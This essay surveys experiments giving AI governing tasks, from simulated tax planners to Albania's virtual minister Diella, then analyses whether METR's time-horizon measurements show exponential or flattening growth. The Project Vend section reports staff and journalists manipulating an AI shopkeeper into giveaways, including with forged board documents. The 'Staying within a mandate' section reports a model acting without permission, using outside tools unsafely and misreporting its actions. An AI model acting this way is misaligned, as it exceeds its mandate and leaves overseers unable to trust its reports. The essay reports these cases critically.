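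AI forecasts are cheap, which could help a government decide what to try. A superforecaster panel can cost more than $10,000 and take a week, while the start-up FutureSearch charges a few dollars and takes ten minutes. A city's AI adviser could compare hundreds of versions of a toll and recommend a few for trial. To find out whether the rankings were any good, the city would also have to try some versions that the adviser had ranked low.

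## What happened when AI systems were given governing tasks?

When an AI forecasts the effects of a toll, the city still decides whether to charge it. Researchers, companies and a few governments have gone further by giving AI systems the job of setting taxes, dividing money, drafting common positions, running a shop or sorting visa applications. These systems have generally had the most freedom in low-stakes tasks.

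### Setting taxes in a simulated economy

*The AI Economist* (2020), by Stephan Zheng and colleagues at the software company Salesforce, describes an AI that set income tax in a small simulated economy. Simulated workers gather wood and stone, trade them and build houses for money, and some earn more per house than others. Each worker learns by trial and error to balance after-tax income against effort. The AI learns in the same way which tax rates produce the highest score, which is total income multiplied by equality. Equality is 1 if everybody has the same amount and 0 if one worker has everything.

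Training the workers and the planner at the same time is unstable, because each keeps changing the conditions the other has adapted to. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) explains that Zheng and colleagues first let the workers get used to random taxes before adding the planner.

They compared the planner with a formula that the economist Emmanuel Saez published in 2001. It gives the best tax rate on an extra dollar earned at income z:

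τ(z) = (1 − G(z)) / (1 − G(z) + α(z) × e(z))

Here e is the percentage by which people's income rises when the share they keep of each extra dollar rises by 1 percent. α is the number of people around income z, who now have less reason to earn more, relative to the number above it, who pay more. G is the value society places on an extra dollar for the people above z, relative to an extra dollar for the average person. If α is 1.5 and e is 0.25, the best rate is 73 percent when G is 0 and 57 percent when G is 0.5. Economists can estimate α and e from data, but G is a value judgment.

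*The AI Economist* (2021) reports that in a simplified economy that fits the formula's assumptions, the AI arrived at nearly the same tax rates as the formula. Both sets of rates did much better than a free market or the American federal tax rates. This shows that the learning method can find the right answer when economists already know it.

In the longer game, the AI scored 16 percent higher than the Saez formula. But Saez designed the formula for a single period, so Zheng and colleagues had to adapt it by re-estimating e at the start of each tax period. The AI also trained against workers who learned to dodge tax by alternating between high and low incomes, so it could adjust to that tactic. The game did not allow workers to emigrate, hire an accountant or vote the planner out. According to the survey, the AI's lead depends on leaving out such behaviour and on the chosen measure of welfare.

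When people recruited online played a version of the game, the AI's taxes lost their 16 percent lead and did about as well as Saez's on the combined score. They did better on a measure that gave more weight to the poor.

### Societies made of language models

Seth Karten and colleagues replaced the simple workers with language models in *LLM Economist* (2025). They gave up to 100 simulated workers profiles based on American census data, and each worker decided how much to work. Another language model proposed tax rates and revised them based on the results. Its rates produced higher total welfare than the Saez formula's, and regular votes among the workers raised welfare further.

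The result depends on whether a language model told to act as, say, a 45-year-old nurse cuts her hours as a real nurse would. The flaws in simulated survey answers are one reason to doubt it. Microsoft researchers found another in 2025 with Magentic Marketplace, a simulated market in which AI agents buy and sell for people. The buying agents tended to accept the first offer they received, which made a quick reply 10 to 30 times as valuable to a seller as a better product. If a planner tested its policies on such agents, the results might reflect the software's quirks more than the behavior of real shoppers.

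Political behaviour in these simulations is just as hard to interpret. In 2024 the start-up Altera put AI agents in the computer game Minecraft under a constitution with a 20 percent tax. The agents paid the tax, heard campaigners argue for and against it, voted on amendments and then changed how much they paid. But developers train language models to follow instructions, so the agents' obedience to a tax law is weak evidence that citizens would obey it.

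### A rule that people voted for

In *Human-centred mechanism design with Democratic AI* (2022), Raphael Koster and colleagues at DeepMind tested an AI's rule for dividing a common fund on people. Four players receive coins each round. One often gets 10, while the others get as few as 2. Each player decides how many to put into the fund, which grows by 60 percent before the rule divides it. If the rule divides the fund equally, players get back only 0.4 coins for each coin they put in, so everybody is tempted to contribute nothing.

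Suppose the rich player puts in 2 of her 10 coins, while three poor players each put in their only 2 coins. The fund of 8 coins grows to 12.8. An equal split gives everyone 3.2 coins, and so does a split in proportion to coins contributed. A third rule splits the fund in proportion to the fraction of their own coins that each player gave, so the rich player gets 0.8 coins and each of the others gets 4.

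The researchers trained an AI on simulated players that imitated people's contributions and votes, to find the rule that would win the most votes. It found a rule close to the third but harsher, under which players who gave less than about half their coins got almost nothing back. New groups of people then played under the AI's rule and under a rival rule, and voted on which to use in a final, paid round. The AI's rule won a majority against each of the three standard rules and against human referees whose pay depended on winning votes.

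Four strangers playing for small sums differ greatly from an electorate. In a country, rich people can move their money abroad or pay for campaigns against the rule. The method also does not protect minorities, since any rule that pleases three players at the expense of the fourth does well. Koster and colleagues warned of a tyranny of the majority. They proposed the method as a way to discover policies for people to consider, and did not recommend government by AI.

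### Drafting what a group can agree on

The Habermas Machine, named after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, has the more modest task of helping groups find common ground. Michael Henry Tessler and colleagues at Google DeepMind presented it in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (2024). Small groups of British participants wrote their opinions on questions such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. One language model drafted several group statements. A second model predicted how each participant would rank the drafts, and a voting rule combined the predictions to choose the best ones. The participants then criticised the chosen statement, and the system revised it.

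Participants preferred the machine's statements to those of human mediators 56 percent of the time. The groups were less divided after the process, and the revised statements gave weight to minority criticisms without abandoning the majority's position. Tessler and colleagues got similar results in a virtual citizens' assembly representative of the British population.

A 56 percent preference for the machine's statements is a small lead, and the human mediators were study participants, so a professional might have done better than the machine. The machine also did not check facts. If everyone in a group wrongly believed that a toll had made the air dirtier, it could have drafted a well-written statement that repeated the error. Agreeing on a statement is also easier than agreeing on a budget, because nobody has to give anything up.

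### Running a shop with real money

In spring 2025, the AI company Anthropic and the testing firm Andon Labs put the AI model Claude Sonnet 3.7 in charge of a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office. They called the experiment Project Vend and the AI shopkeeper Claudius. Claudius chose the stock, found suppliers, set prices and answered customers' messages, while people did the physical work. They instructed it to make a profit and not to run out of money.

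Claudius started with about $1,000 and had less than $800 a month later. It passed up an offer of $100 for a six-pack of a Scottish soft drink that cost $15 online. After a customer asked for a metal cube as a joke, it bought metal cubes and sold them at a loss. Staff talked it into giving out discount codes and free goods. When an employee pointed out that nearly all the customers were getting a staff discount, Claudius announced that it would end the discount but was offering it again within days.

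In a second phase, which Anthropic reported in December 2025, newer models with better software ran shops in three cities. They did much better, and weekly losses became rare. Anthropic attributed most of the improvement to procedures, such as making the AI check costs and delivery times before it quoted a price. An AI chief executive, added to impose discipline, helped less. It granted customers' requests for lenient treatment about eight times as often as it refused them.

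Journalists at the Wall Street Journal then tested a shop in their newsroom, and it lost more than $1,000. They persuaded the AI to give away almost everything, including a PlayStation. When Anthropic added the AI chief executive, a reporter used forged documents to show that the board had suspended the chief executive's powers, and the AI accepted them.

Later models may be harder to fool, but people have more to gain from fooling a government. These customers were after snacks and amusement, while a government can grant a contract, a visa or a tax exemption. Being fooled by forged documents is the failure most relevant to rule by AI, because an administrator has to know who is entitled to give it orders.

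### Albania's Diella

Diella came closer to holding public power, at least in name. In September 2025 Prime Minister Edi Rama promised that it would manage and award all public tenders and make them completely free of corruption, according to Reporter.gr's *Ράμα*. His government gave no details of human oversight. Officials soon qualified the promise, and MIR Online's *Transparent, Incorruptible—and Unaccountable?* notes that they did not intend to hand procurement to Diella alone.

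Diella has no legal powers of its own. Two presidential decrees made Prime Minister Rama responsible for setting up and running a "virtual minister". The avatar therefore addressed parliament during his speaking time, according to Koha's *"Diella" speaks in the Assembly*. Thirty-nine opposition members of parliament asked the Constitutional Court to strike down the relevant parts of the decrees, and the court dismissed the request on 8 October 2026.

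Radio Nacional's *Rrëzimi i kërkesës për shfuqizimin e "Diellës", Kushtetuesja zbardh vendimin* (2026) sets out the court's reasoning, which was published a month later. The court described Diella as a platform without legal personality or the capacity to act independently, and found that the decrees had not made it a member of the cabinet. It held that a technological system cannot create, extend, transfer or replace the powers that the law gives to officials, and that an official who uses AI remains responsible for the result. It also said that institutions must be able to suspend such a system if someone might be tampering with its data.

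ATV's *Propao pokušaj razrješenja albanske AI ministarke* reports that the court never decided whether the appointment was constitutional, because it found it could not hear the case on the grounds the opposition had chosen. Two judges dissented and would have struck the provisions down, according to *Kushtetuesja rrëzon kërkesën për shfuqizimin e dekreteve për ministren virtuale* (2026).

Diella's work has been clerical. It began in January 2025 as an assistant on the state's website for public services. By September 2025 it had handled 972,000 interactions, and 36,000 documents carried its digital seal, according to the government page quoted in Java News' *Padia e PD kundër ministres Diella, Gjykata Kushtetuese tërhiqet për vendim*. According to a video message in Diella's name, covered in 24 Ore's *Ministrja Diella prezanton modelin e ri të Prokurimeve të Përqendruara*, the totals had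 reached more than 3 million interactions and 160,000 documents by November 2026. The message presented procurement as a new task, so Diella had apparently awarded no contracts in its first 14 months as minister.

The plan announced that month is also more modest than the original promise. According to Albeu's *Rama on the new procurement model*, AI will analyse risks and prepare paperwork, and Diella will keep a virtual file on each business so that firms don't have to collect documents for every bid. This could save firms time, but it is a much smaller role than choosing the winner.

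Corruption would still be possible even if Diella did choose winners. An official can write a tender so that only a friend's company qualifies, and an honest evaluator would then pick that company. The people who build and maintain the software also have influence. 24 Ore's *OCCRP*, which relays an investigation by a network of reporters on organised crime, reports that the state agency that developed Diella came under investigation over rigged tenders. Diella's own development was not among the suspect contracts, and no court had convicted anyone by September 2026.

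### Governments that delegate decisions

Some governments let software make decisions with legal effect, usually within tight limits. Canada's immigration department began a trial in 2018 with visitor visa applications from China and India. The software identifies straightforward applications using rules that machine learning derived from officers' past decisions. It can approve an applicant's eligibility by itself, though an officer still checks for criminal records and security risks. Only an officer can refuse an application, but the software's mistakes in an applicant's favour can go uncaught.

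Since 2017, German law has allowed fully automatic administrative decisions only where a specific law permits them and an official would have had no discretion. The United Arab Emirates announced an AI system as a member of its cabinet from January 2026, but the system's role is advisory.

### Robodebt

Australia's Robodebt scheme, which used simple automation and no AI, shows what can happen without such limits. From 2015 the government compared the earnings welfare recipients had reported with their annual income in tax records. Benefits depended on income in each two-week period, but the tax records gave only a yearly total, so the system divided that total by 26.

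Suppose a student earned A$26,000 in half a year of full-time work and correctly claimed benefits for the other half, when she earned nothing. The system averaged her income over the whole year, to A$1,000 a fortnight, calculated that she had undeclared income while on benefits, and sent her a bill. People in her position had to prove such bills wrong, often with payslips from years before.

The method had no basis in law. In 2020 the government agreed to refund A$721 million collected on about 470,000 debts, and in 2025 it agreed to a further A$475 million in compensation. A royal commission, a public inquiry that can compel evidence, called the scheme "crude and cruel" in 2023 and found that officials had received legal warnings before it began.

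A modern AI would probably have detected that people's earnings vary over a year, but some officials had also noticed this. Better reasoning would have helped only if the people in charge had listened to it, or if the system had been able to block the bills. Few governments would want to give software that kind of veto over ministers.

### Staying within a mandate

An administrator with delegated powers must stay within them and report truthfully what it has done. In OpenAI's tests, GPT-6.1 Astra, a model planned for release in October 2026, sometimes failed to do either. It sometimes continued a task without asking for permission and used outside tools when that was unsafe, according to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*. Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, adds that in some tests it did not accurately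 disclose its actions. OpenAI shelved the release in September. The model had also become better at finishing difficult tasks, and Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* reports that OpenAI finds it hard to make a model push through obstacles while keeping it within its permitted scope. An administrator with that persistence might treat a legal limit as another obstacle. The tests covered office and coding work, so they can't show how often an AI official would exceed its powers, but they are evidence that greater capability does not by itself keep a model within its limits.

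### Who chose the objective

In all of these cases, people decided what the system should aim for.

| System | Objective | Who chose it |
|---|---|---|
| AI Economist | total income × equality | the researchers |
| Democratic AI | the most votes from players | the researchers |
| Habermas Machine | a statement the group would rank highly | the researchers |
| Project Vend | profit | Anthropic and Andon Labs |
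| Diella | faster and cleaner procurement | the Albanian government |
| Robodebt | recovering overpaid benefits | the Australian government |

The choice of objective affects the result even when the AI does its job perfectly. Suppose one tax policy yields a total income of 100 with equality of 0.5, and another yields 80 with equality of 0.7. The AI Economist would choose the second, because it multiplies income by equality and the scores are 50 and 56. An AI told to maximise income would choose the first. Both choices would be correct for the objective given, so better reasoning would not remove the difference.

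Democratic AI and the Habermas Machine did the most to base their aims on the preferences of the people affected, but the researchers still decided whose preferences counted and how to combine them. If Koster and colleagues had told their AI to make the least satisfied player as satisfied as possible, it might have chosen a rule more favourable to the rich player. None of the trials tested whether voters would accept an AI's authority to make such choices, which is a question of political legitimacy.

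A system's stated objective can also differ from the one that drives it. Robodebt's official purpose was to recover money that people owed, but the Australian government had already counted on more than a billion dollars of savings from it. A more accurate system would have found fewer debts and missed that target.

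## Do the measurements show exponential growth or a curve that is flattening?

Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a model in use in spring 2025, had a time horizon of about an hour on METR's tasks. By February 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 had reached about 12 hours. Plotted in hours, the line rises steeply, but another widely used index shows a steady climb over the same period. Three researchers at the University of Pennsylvania interpret METR's data up to late 2025 as the middle of an S-curve that may soon level off.

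### From test results to a time horizon

METR first measures how long tasks take people. It pays professionals in software, machine learning and computer security, who average about five years' experience, to attempt tasks that range from looking up a fact to building and training a small AI model. A task's length is the geometric mean of the successful times, so if one person takes one hour and another takes four, the task counts as two hours long. Where METR has no usable times, an expert estimates the length.

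An AI model then attempts each task several times, and a program marks every attempt as a pass or a fail. METR fits a curve to the results:

p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here p is the chance that the model completes a task that takes a person time t, h is the model's time horizon, and β is how sharply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, p is one half. METR's figures for Opus 4.6 imply a β of about 0.6. With that value, a model completes 80 percent of tasks a tenth as long as its horizon and 20 percent of tasks ten times as long. A model with a 12-hour horizon at 50 percent reliability therefore has a horizon of little more than one hour at 80 percent.

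This curve is also logistic, but it describes how one model performs on tasks of different lengths. Fitting it requires no assumption about how horizons change from year to year.

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that the horizon measures task difficulty, although people often take it to be the time an AI can work on its own. It also explains that AI systems usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster than people. The human times come from people new to the project, much like freelancers, so an employee who knows the code might need far less time.

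### The series and its errors

In January 2026, METR (2026) enlarged its suite from 170 to 228 tasks and remeasured 14 models. The table gives some of the results and the later figure for Opus 4.6.

| Model | Released | 50% horizon in minutes | Doublings since GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 | – |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 60 | 4.1 |
| o3 | April 2025 | 121 | 5.1 |
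| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 214 | 5.9 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 320 | 6.5 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 719 | 7.7 |

In the January data, the horizon doubled every 196 days from 2019 onward, which is about 3.6-fold growth a year. It doubled every 131 days from 2023 onward and every 89 days from 2024 onward, and the latter is about 17-fold growth a year. An exponential has a constant doubling time, so the horizon grew faster than exponentially. Some of the acceleration came from the change of tasks, which lowered the scores of older models and raised those of newer ones. On the old suite, the doubling time from 2024 onward was 109 days.

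In March, METR (2026) corrected a mistake in its curve fitting. The software had penalised steep curves, so the fitted success rates fell too gently as tasks got longer. Because most of the tasks are shorter than a strong model's horizon, this put the 50 percent point at too long a task length. Removing the penalty cut recent models' estimated horizons by up to 20 percent. The Opus 4.6 figure in the table includes the correction, but the other figures predate it.

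Other reasonable choices would lower the Opus 4.6 figure further. About 15 percent of the tasks are public, and without them its horizon falls from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes, mainly because it did so well on a handful of machine-learning research tasks. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on them. Errors in the task lengths probably inflate the figure too, since many of the longest recorded times will be overestimates. METR estimates, with a lot of uncertainty, that correcting for this might lower the figure by another 25 to 40 percent.

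A model's estimated time horizon can fall when its performance improves. If Opus 4.6 had passed every task shorter than 15 minutes, its horizon would have been 9 hours instead of 12. A few failures on easy tasks make the fitted curve less steep, so it reaches 50 percent at a longer task length.

An error that multiplies every horizon by the same factor does not change the doubling time. If all the horizons were half as long, the trend would reach each horizon about four months later. Errors that affect only the strongest models matter more because they change the slope at the end of the trend. Leaving out the public tasks greatly changes the estimate only for Opus 4.6, and its horizon without them, 7 hours 11 minutes, would still be well ahead of Opus 4.5's.

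Critics have attacked the tasks as well as the statistics. *How to game the METR plot*, posted on the forum LessWrong in December 2025, points out that most of that year's progress fell between horizons of one and four hours, where the original suite had only 14 tasks. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* objects that the tasks are contrived and that METR timed too few people and recruited too heavily from its own circles. Thomas Kwa, one of the method's main developers, wrote in a 2026 note for METR that he still believes the core results but that many people overstate the precision of the measurements.

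By spring 2026 the suite had few tasks left that were hard for the best models. None was longer than 30 hours, and METR had timed people on only five of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more. In May, METR added Claude Mythos Preview with an estimate of 16 hours or more and warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. When a model passes nearly every task, the task length at which it would fail half the time is longer than the available tasks, so the estimate depends mostly on the assumed shape of the curve relating success to task length.

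*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) describes a new suite that METR published on 20 November 2026, with much longer and more open-ended tasks. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) relays a report in The Information that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the horizon is doubling roughly every 3.6 months. This rate fits the earlier series. Going from 12 hours in February to 40 hours in September would mean one doubling every four months, although the two figures come from different tasks.

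### Why one chart curves and the other is straight

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), from the research organisation Epoch AI, combines models' scores on many benchmarks into one number. Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June 2024) scores 130 and GPT-5 (August 2025) scores 150. The index has risen roughly in a straight line, which became steeper in 2024, while METR's horizon over the same years looks exponential.

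The two measures rest on nearly the same formula. In the ECI, a model's expected score on a benchmark is

1 / (1 + exp(−α(C − D)))

where C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty and α is how sharply the benchmark separates strong models from weak ones. METR's formula becomes the same one if C is the logarithm of the horizon and D is the logarithm of the task's length. Adding a fixed amount to C therefore multiplies the horizon by a fixed factor. Suppose that capability rises by 15 points a year and that every 5 points double the horizon. The index goes from 100 to 115 to 130, while the horizon goes from 1 hour to 8 hours to 64.

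In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Nguyen and Fithian (2026) used METR's data to give each of 26 models an ability score without converting it into minutes. After rescaling, the leading models' scores matched the logarithms of METR's horizons almost perfectly, with an R² of 0.996.

The choice of scale affects what people call a slowdown. In minutes, Opus 4.6 gained about 400 over Opus 4.5, more than the 320 from all earlier progress. In doublings, it gained 1.2, compared with 6.5 between GPT-4 and Opus 4.5. Hardly anyone would claim that one new version achieved more than all earlier AI, so it seems unwise to treat minutes as amounts of capability. But the logarithmic scale doesn't have natural units either. Its steps are equal only by formula, and a rise from 130 to 140 on the ECI need not be as useful to a government as one from 140 to 150.

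The length of tasks AI can complete, measured in minutes, can therefore grow exponentially without AI becoming exponentially more useful. Progress may also be substantial even if the ECI rises in a straight line.

### The case for a sigmoid

In the February 2026 preprint *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, Ge, Bastani and Bastani fitted a logistic curve to the horizons, in minutes, of the 15 models that METR had labelled state of the art, from GPT-2 in 2019 to GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November 2025. The curve with the smallest average squared error had its inflection point on 6 June 2025. METR had argued that a logistic curve fitted poorly because nothing in the data showed growth slowing.

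The paper's sigmoid curve followed the recent data closely. Its average squared error was 27, compared with 340 for METR's exponential. The square roots of these figures give typical errors of about 5 minutes for the sigmoid and 18 minutes for the exponential.

Squared error in minutes gives nearly all the weight to the latest models. A curve that misses GPT-5.1-Codex-Max's 173 minutes by 10 percent adds about 300 to the total squared error, while one that gives GPT-4 a horizon of zero, instead of the 5.4 minutes it had on the old suite, adds only 29. METR fitted its exponential to the logarithms of the horizons, where being wrong by a factor of two counts equally for every model. An exponential chosen to minimise squared error in minutes would have scored 340 or better, and the sigmoid has an extra parameter to adjust. METR's confidence interval for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max ran from 81 to 411 minutes,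 so a difference of 13 minutes in the typical error is weak evidence for either curve.

Ge and colleagues do not rely on the fit alone. They think that two technologies produced the growth. Developers first improved the base models with more data and larger networks, and those gains began to level off. From late 2024 they trained models to reason through a problem in steps before answering, which started a second wave. The preprint multiplies the two together:

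horizon = γ₁ × base × (1 + γ₂ × reasoning)

Base and reasoning each follow a sigmoid over time, and γ₁ and γ₂ set how much each contributes. The reasoning term is zero for models without reasoning. In the fit to the data, the base sigmoid has its inflection on 21 November 2024 and the reasoning sigmoid on 6 June 2026. Progress would then flatten unless another breakthrough of similar size arrived.

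They also proved a theorem about a simpler version, which multiplies together several sigmoids with evenly spaced inflection points. Before the first inflection point, the product grows exponentially, at a rate equal to the sum of the components' growth rates. Growth slows each time a component passes its inflection point, because that component soon stops contributing. Once the last component has passed its inflection point, the product is at least a quarter of its ceiling. If three components each doubled every year at first, the product would grow eightfold a year, then about fourfold, then twofold, before leveling off.

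In the theorem, percentage growth can only fall, but METR's doubling times became shorter, which means percentage growth rose. The model that Ge and colleagues fitted to the data allows growth to speed up, because its reasoning term adds nothing until reasoning models appear. The theorem shows how a long boom could end, but it doesn't account for the earlier acceleration.

Ge and colleagues acknowledge that they judged every curve on the same data they used to fit it, and that their combined model has more parameters than METR's. They also acknowledge that the error comparisons are unfair because they fitted the curves in different ways, that nobody has tested whether base and reasoning ability multiply, and that two components are a crude summary of AI research. They call continued exponential growth plausible and say they aim to show how fragile the forecasts are. The version for ICML,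 a machine-learning conference, has a bolder title, *Position: AI Capabilities Are Not Increasing Exponentially*, but in the abstract they still disclaim any rigorous forecast.

### What happened to the ceiling

The preprint shows the sigmoid's ceiling in a chart but doesn't state its value. A rough estimate is possible because a logistic curve reaches half its ceiling at its inflection point, which here falls in early June 2025. On METR's old suite, o3 had a horizon of 94 minutes in April 2025 and Grok 4 had one of 109 minutes in July, so the curve must have been near 100 minutes at the inflection point. That puts the ceiling at about 200 minutes.

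| Model | Task suite | 50% horizon | Multiple of the ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | old | 289 minutes | 1.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | January 2026 | 12 hours | 3.6 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | January 2026 | at least 16 hours | at least 4.8 |
| GPT-6 Astra | November 2026 | about 40 hours | about 12 |

Opus 4.5 is the cleanest test, because METR measured it on the suite that Ge and colleagues used. METR added the model to its chart in December 2025, before the preprint came out, but it was not among the preprint's 15 models. Its confidence interval ran from 110 to 1,268 minutes, too wide for this one result to settle the question.

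The later models are much further above the ceiling, but they were measured on different tasks. Switching to the January suite raised GPT-5's horizon by 55 percent, the largest increase for any model. Reducing Opus 4.6's horizon by the same factor would still leave about 460 minutes. Getting it down to 200 minutes would also require leaving out the public tasks and applying METR's correction for errors in task lengths. No comparable adjustments would bring a horizon of a working week down to 200 minutes, so the plain sigmoid was wrong about where growth would stop.

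The two-sigmoid model is harder to test because its forecast stayed close to METR's old exponential until about July 2026. Both forecasts seem to have been too low. Doubling every 196 days from GPT-5.1-Codex-Max's 173 minutes would have put the horizon at a little over six hours by July, but Opus 4.6 had already reached about twice that in February. The two-sigmoid model predicted that the curve would start to flatten after July. METR's November figures show no sign of this, but they cover only the first few months of that period.

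The failure of one sigmoid does not rule out another with a higher ceiling. A logistic curve that will end at 1,200 hours grows only 1 percent more slowly than an exponential when it passes 12 hours. METR's measurements can be off by a factor of two, so they could not detect that difference. METR similarly warns that small changes in the data can give very different ceilings when only the left side of the curve is visible.

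### Evidence that progress sped up

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (April 2026) compared eight curves on four measures of progress since roughly 2023: the ECI, the logarithm of METR's horizon, an index of mathematics benchmarks, and an index based on WeirdML, a test of unusual machine-learning problems. Epoch fitted each curve to the earlier data and scored it on how well it predicted the following six months, then added more data and repeated the test. This is a harder test than the one Ge and colleagues used, because it scores each curve only on data that were not used to fit it.

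Progress had sped up on three of the four measures. The curve that predicted best overall was a pair of straight lines, one for reasoning models and one for other models. Reasoning models started higher and improved two to three times as fast. Several other accelerating curves predicted almost as well, so Epoch could not say exactly how fast progress was.

A single straight line fitted the WeirdML results best, with no sign of acceleration. The test gives a model only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, conditions developers had not been training models for. Epoch AI also had only about a year of WeirdML results from before reasoning models, which may be too little to reveal a change.

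Of the eight curves Epoch tested, five could only accelerate, one was a single straight line, and two allowed the slope to change in either direction. Epoch would probably have noticed if the later slope had been clearly lower than the earlier one. But it tested no logistic curve, so it could not have found a gradual approach to a ceiling.

A more recent estimate points the same way. Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* summarises a November 2026 METR report on Anthropic, which focused on how much AI is speeding up AI research. METR estimated that capabilities, measured by the ECI, had advanced about twice as fast since October 2025 as in the previous 19 months, with an interval of roughly 1.3 to 3 times. The result depends heavily on models that Anthropic has not released. From public models alone, one could argue that Claude Mythos Preview was a single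 jump and the pace was otherwise unchanged. Anthropic also redacted parts of the report, including the analysis of possible bottlenecks, so outsiders can check only some of the reasoning.

### Some minutes are easier than others

METR's formula assumes that each tenfold increase in task length makes a task harder for AI by the same amount. Nguyen and Fithian instead estimated the relationship between length and difficulty from the data. Their curve is close to a straight line over most of the range but almost flat between 2 and 30 minutes, so a 20-minute task in METR's suite is hardly more difficult for an AI than a 3-minute one. Extending an AI's time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases and look the same on METR's chart.

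To check their version, they repeatedly withheld some families of tasks from it and used it to predict the results on those tasks. It did better than METR's formula on all 12 scores they calculated, mostly because its estimates were better for models with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes.

They say they do not challenge the exponential trend itself, but their finding makes the recent part of it more impressive. Between GPT-4 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the horizon grew 17-fold in 23 months, mostly in the easy stretch. Between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Opus 4.6, it grew 12-fold in about a year, all in the harder stretch. If capability had been flattening, the harder stretch should have taken longer.

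It also makes extrapolation riskier. Nguyen and Fithian see no reason why tasks that take a week or a month should continue the pattern of shorter ones. There could be another flat region, where horizons would grow quickly without much real progress, or a steep one, where AI would appear to stall. METR's November suite includes tasks in that range, and the lengths of its longest ones are estimates.

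### From software to societies

This evidence is mostly about writing software and solving mathematical problems. Developers can train models for such work by reinforcement learning, in which a model makes many attempts and a program rewards the ones that succeed. Epoch AI warns that progress may not have sped up in the same way on tasks whose answers are harder to check.

For a city's transport department, finding the toll that raises the most money in a given traffic model is a software task, and an AI system with a longer time horizon will probably do it better. But no program can check whether $9 or $15 is the right charge, because that is partly a value judgement.

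METR's November tests included some of this harder-to-check work. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and METR's staff considered none of them useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. These two tasks are closer to policy work than debugging is, though neither involves predicting or managing people.

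These results come from a single round of tests, so they show a level of performance but not how fast it is improving. Earlier work by METR found similar exponential growth in several other fields, starting from different levels. Suppose a model's horizon for policy judgement is a hundredth of its horizon for software. If both double every four months, judgement is 6.6 doublings behind and will reach today's software level in a little over two years. If judgement improves much more slowly, because nobody can supply the training signal, the delay could be decades.

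Human time may not be a sensible measure of difficulty outside software. Nguyen and Fithian cite a METR study that found it poorly predicted which video-understanding tasks AI could do, and another study that found the same for a broad range of economic tasks. Political decisions are an extreme case. Even if Governor Hochul had taken only ten minutes to decide to pause New York's congestion toll, the decision would not have been a ten-minute task in METR's sense.

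Records of AI at work suggest slower progress than the tests do. Ramez Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, uses data from OpenAI and Google on how their own staff use AI. The length of research task that AI could complete inside OpenAI with 80 percent reliability grew much more slowly from June to October 2026 than extrapolations of METR's chart implied. Naam attributes this to the messiness of real work, which automatically marked tests leave out. METR has similarly reported that models did worse on messier tasks and when people judged the work as a whole. The company data may understate progress, however, because staff choose which tasks to give AI. If they give better models harder jobs, the success rate can stay flat while the models improve.

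Forecasting is a useful middle case because it is about societies and its answers can eventually be checked. By July 2026, AI roughly matched superforecasters on ForecastBench. The benchmark's Brier scores cannot fall below zero, so progress on that scale has to level off even if the forecasters keep getting better. AI's match with superforecasters suggests that it can learn to reason about politics and economics when it gets enough feedback. Forecasting questions provide thousands of checked answers a year, while a city may get only one from its congestion charge, and a pension reform may take decades to provide any.

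## Can a growth trend reveal when it will end?

The logistic curve that Ge and colleagues fitted to METR's time horizons levelled off at about 200 minutes, and new models soon passed that ceiling. More careful statistics would not have helped much, because the early part of a sigmoid contains very little information about where it will level off.

### How a ceiling stays hidden

On a logistic curve, the growth rate is r(1 − y/L), where y is the current level and L is the ceiling. Suppose a quantity doubles every 4 months at first. Its doubling time rises to only about 4.4 months at a tenth of the ceiling, and to 8 months at half the ceiling, which is the inflection point.

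The table also gives the average doubling time over the 6.5 doublings before each point, because METR's horizon doubled that many times between GPT-4 and Claude Opus 4.5.

| Share of the ceiling reached | Doubling time at that moment | Average over the previous 6.5 doublings | Growth still possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 4.04 months | 4.01 months | 100-fold |
| 10% | 4.4 months | 4.1 months | 10-fold |
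| 25% | 5.3 months | 4.3 months | 4-fold |
| 50% | 8 months | 4.6 months | 2-fold |

METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) gives the doubling time since 2023 a confidence interval of 107 to 161 days, or 3.5 to 5.3 months. *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, an outside reanalysis, estimates 3.7 to 5.1 months but notes that the true range is wider, because the reanalysis treats the human task times as exact. Both ranges include every average in the table. So AI could have been at its inflection point when METR took the measurements, and the estimated doubling time might still have been about the same as with a ceiling 50 times higher.

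Comparing only the newest models would not reveal an early slowdown either. A horizon that doubles every 4 months grows 8-fold in a year, while one that doubles every 4.4 months grows about 6.5-fold. That difference of about a fifth is well within METR's margin of error, even though the margin is somewhat smaller for comparisons between models. A slowdown at the inflection point is much easier to see, because the horizon can at most double from then on, but by then the curve has already bent.

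A modest uncertainty about when a growth curve will bend also creates a large uncertainty about its ceiling. Two logistic curves can start out almost identically but bend two years apart. If the doubling time is 4 months, the later curve doubles six more times, so its ceiling is 64 times as high. Anyone who predicts that AI will level off below what governing requires therefore needs to estimate the date of the bend to well within two years.

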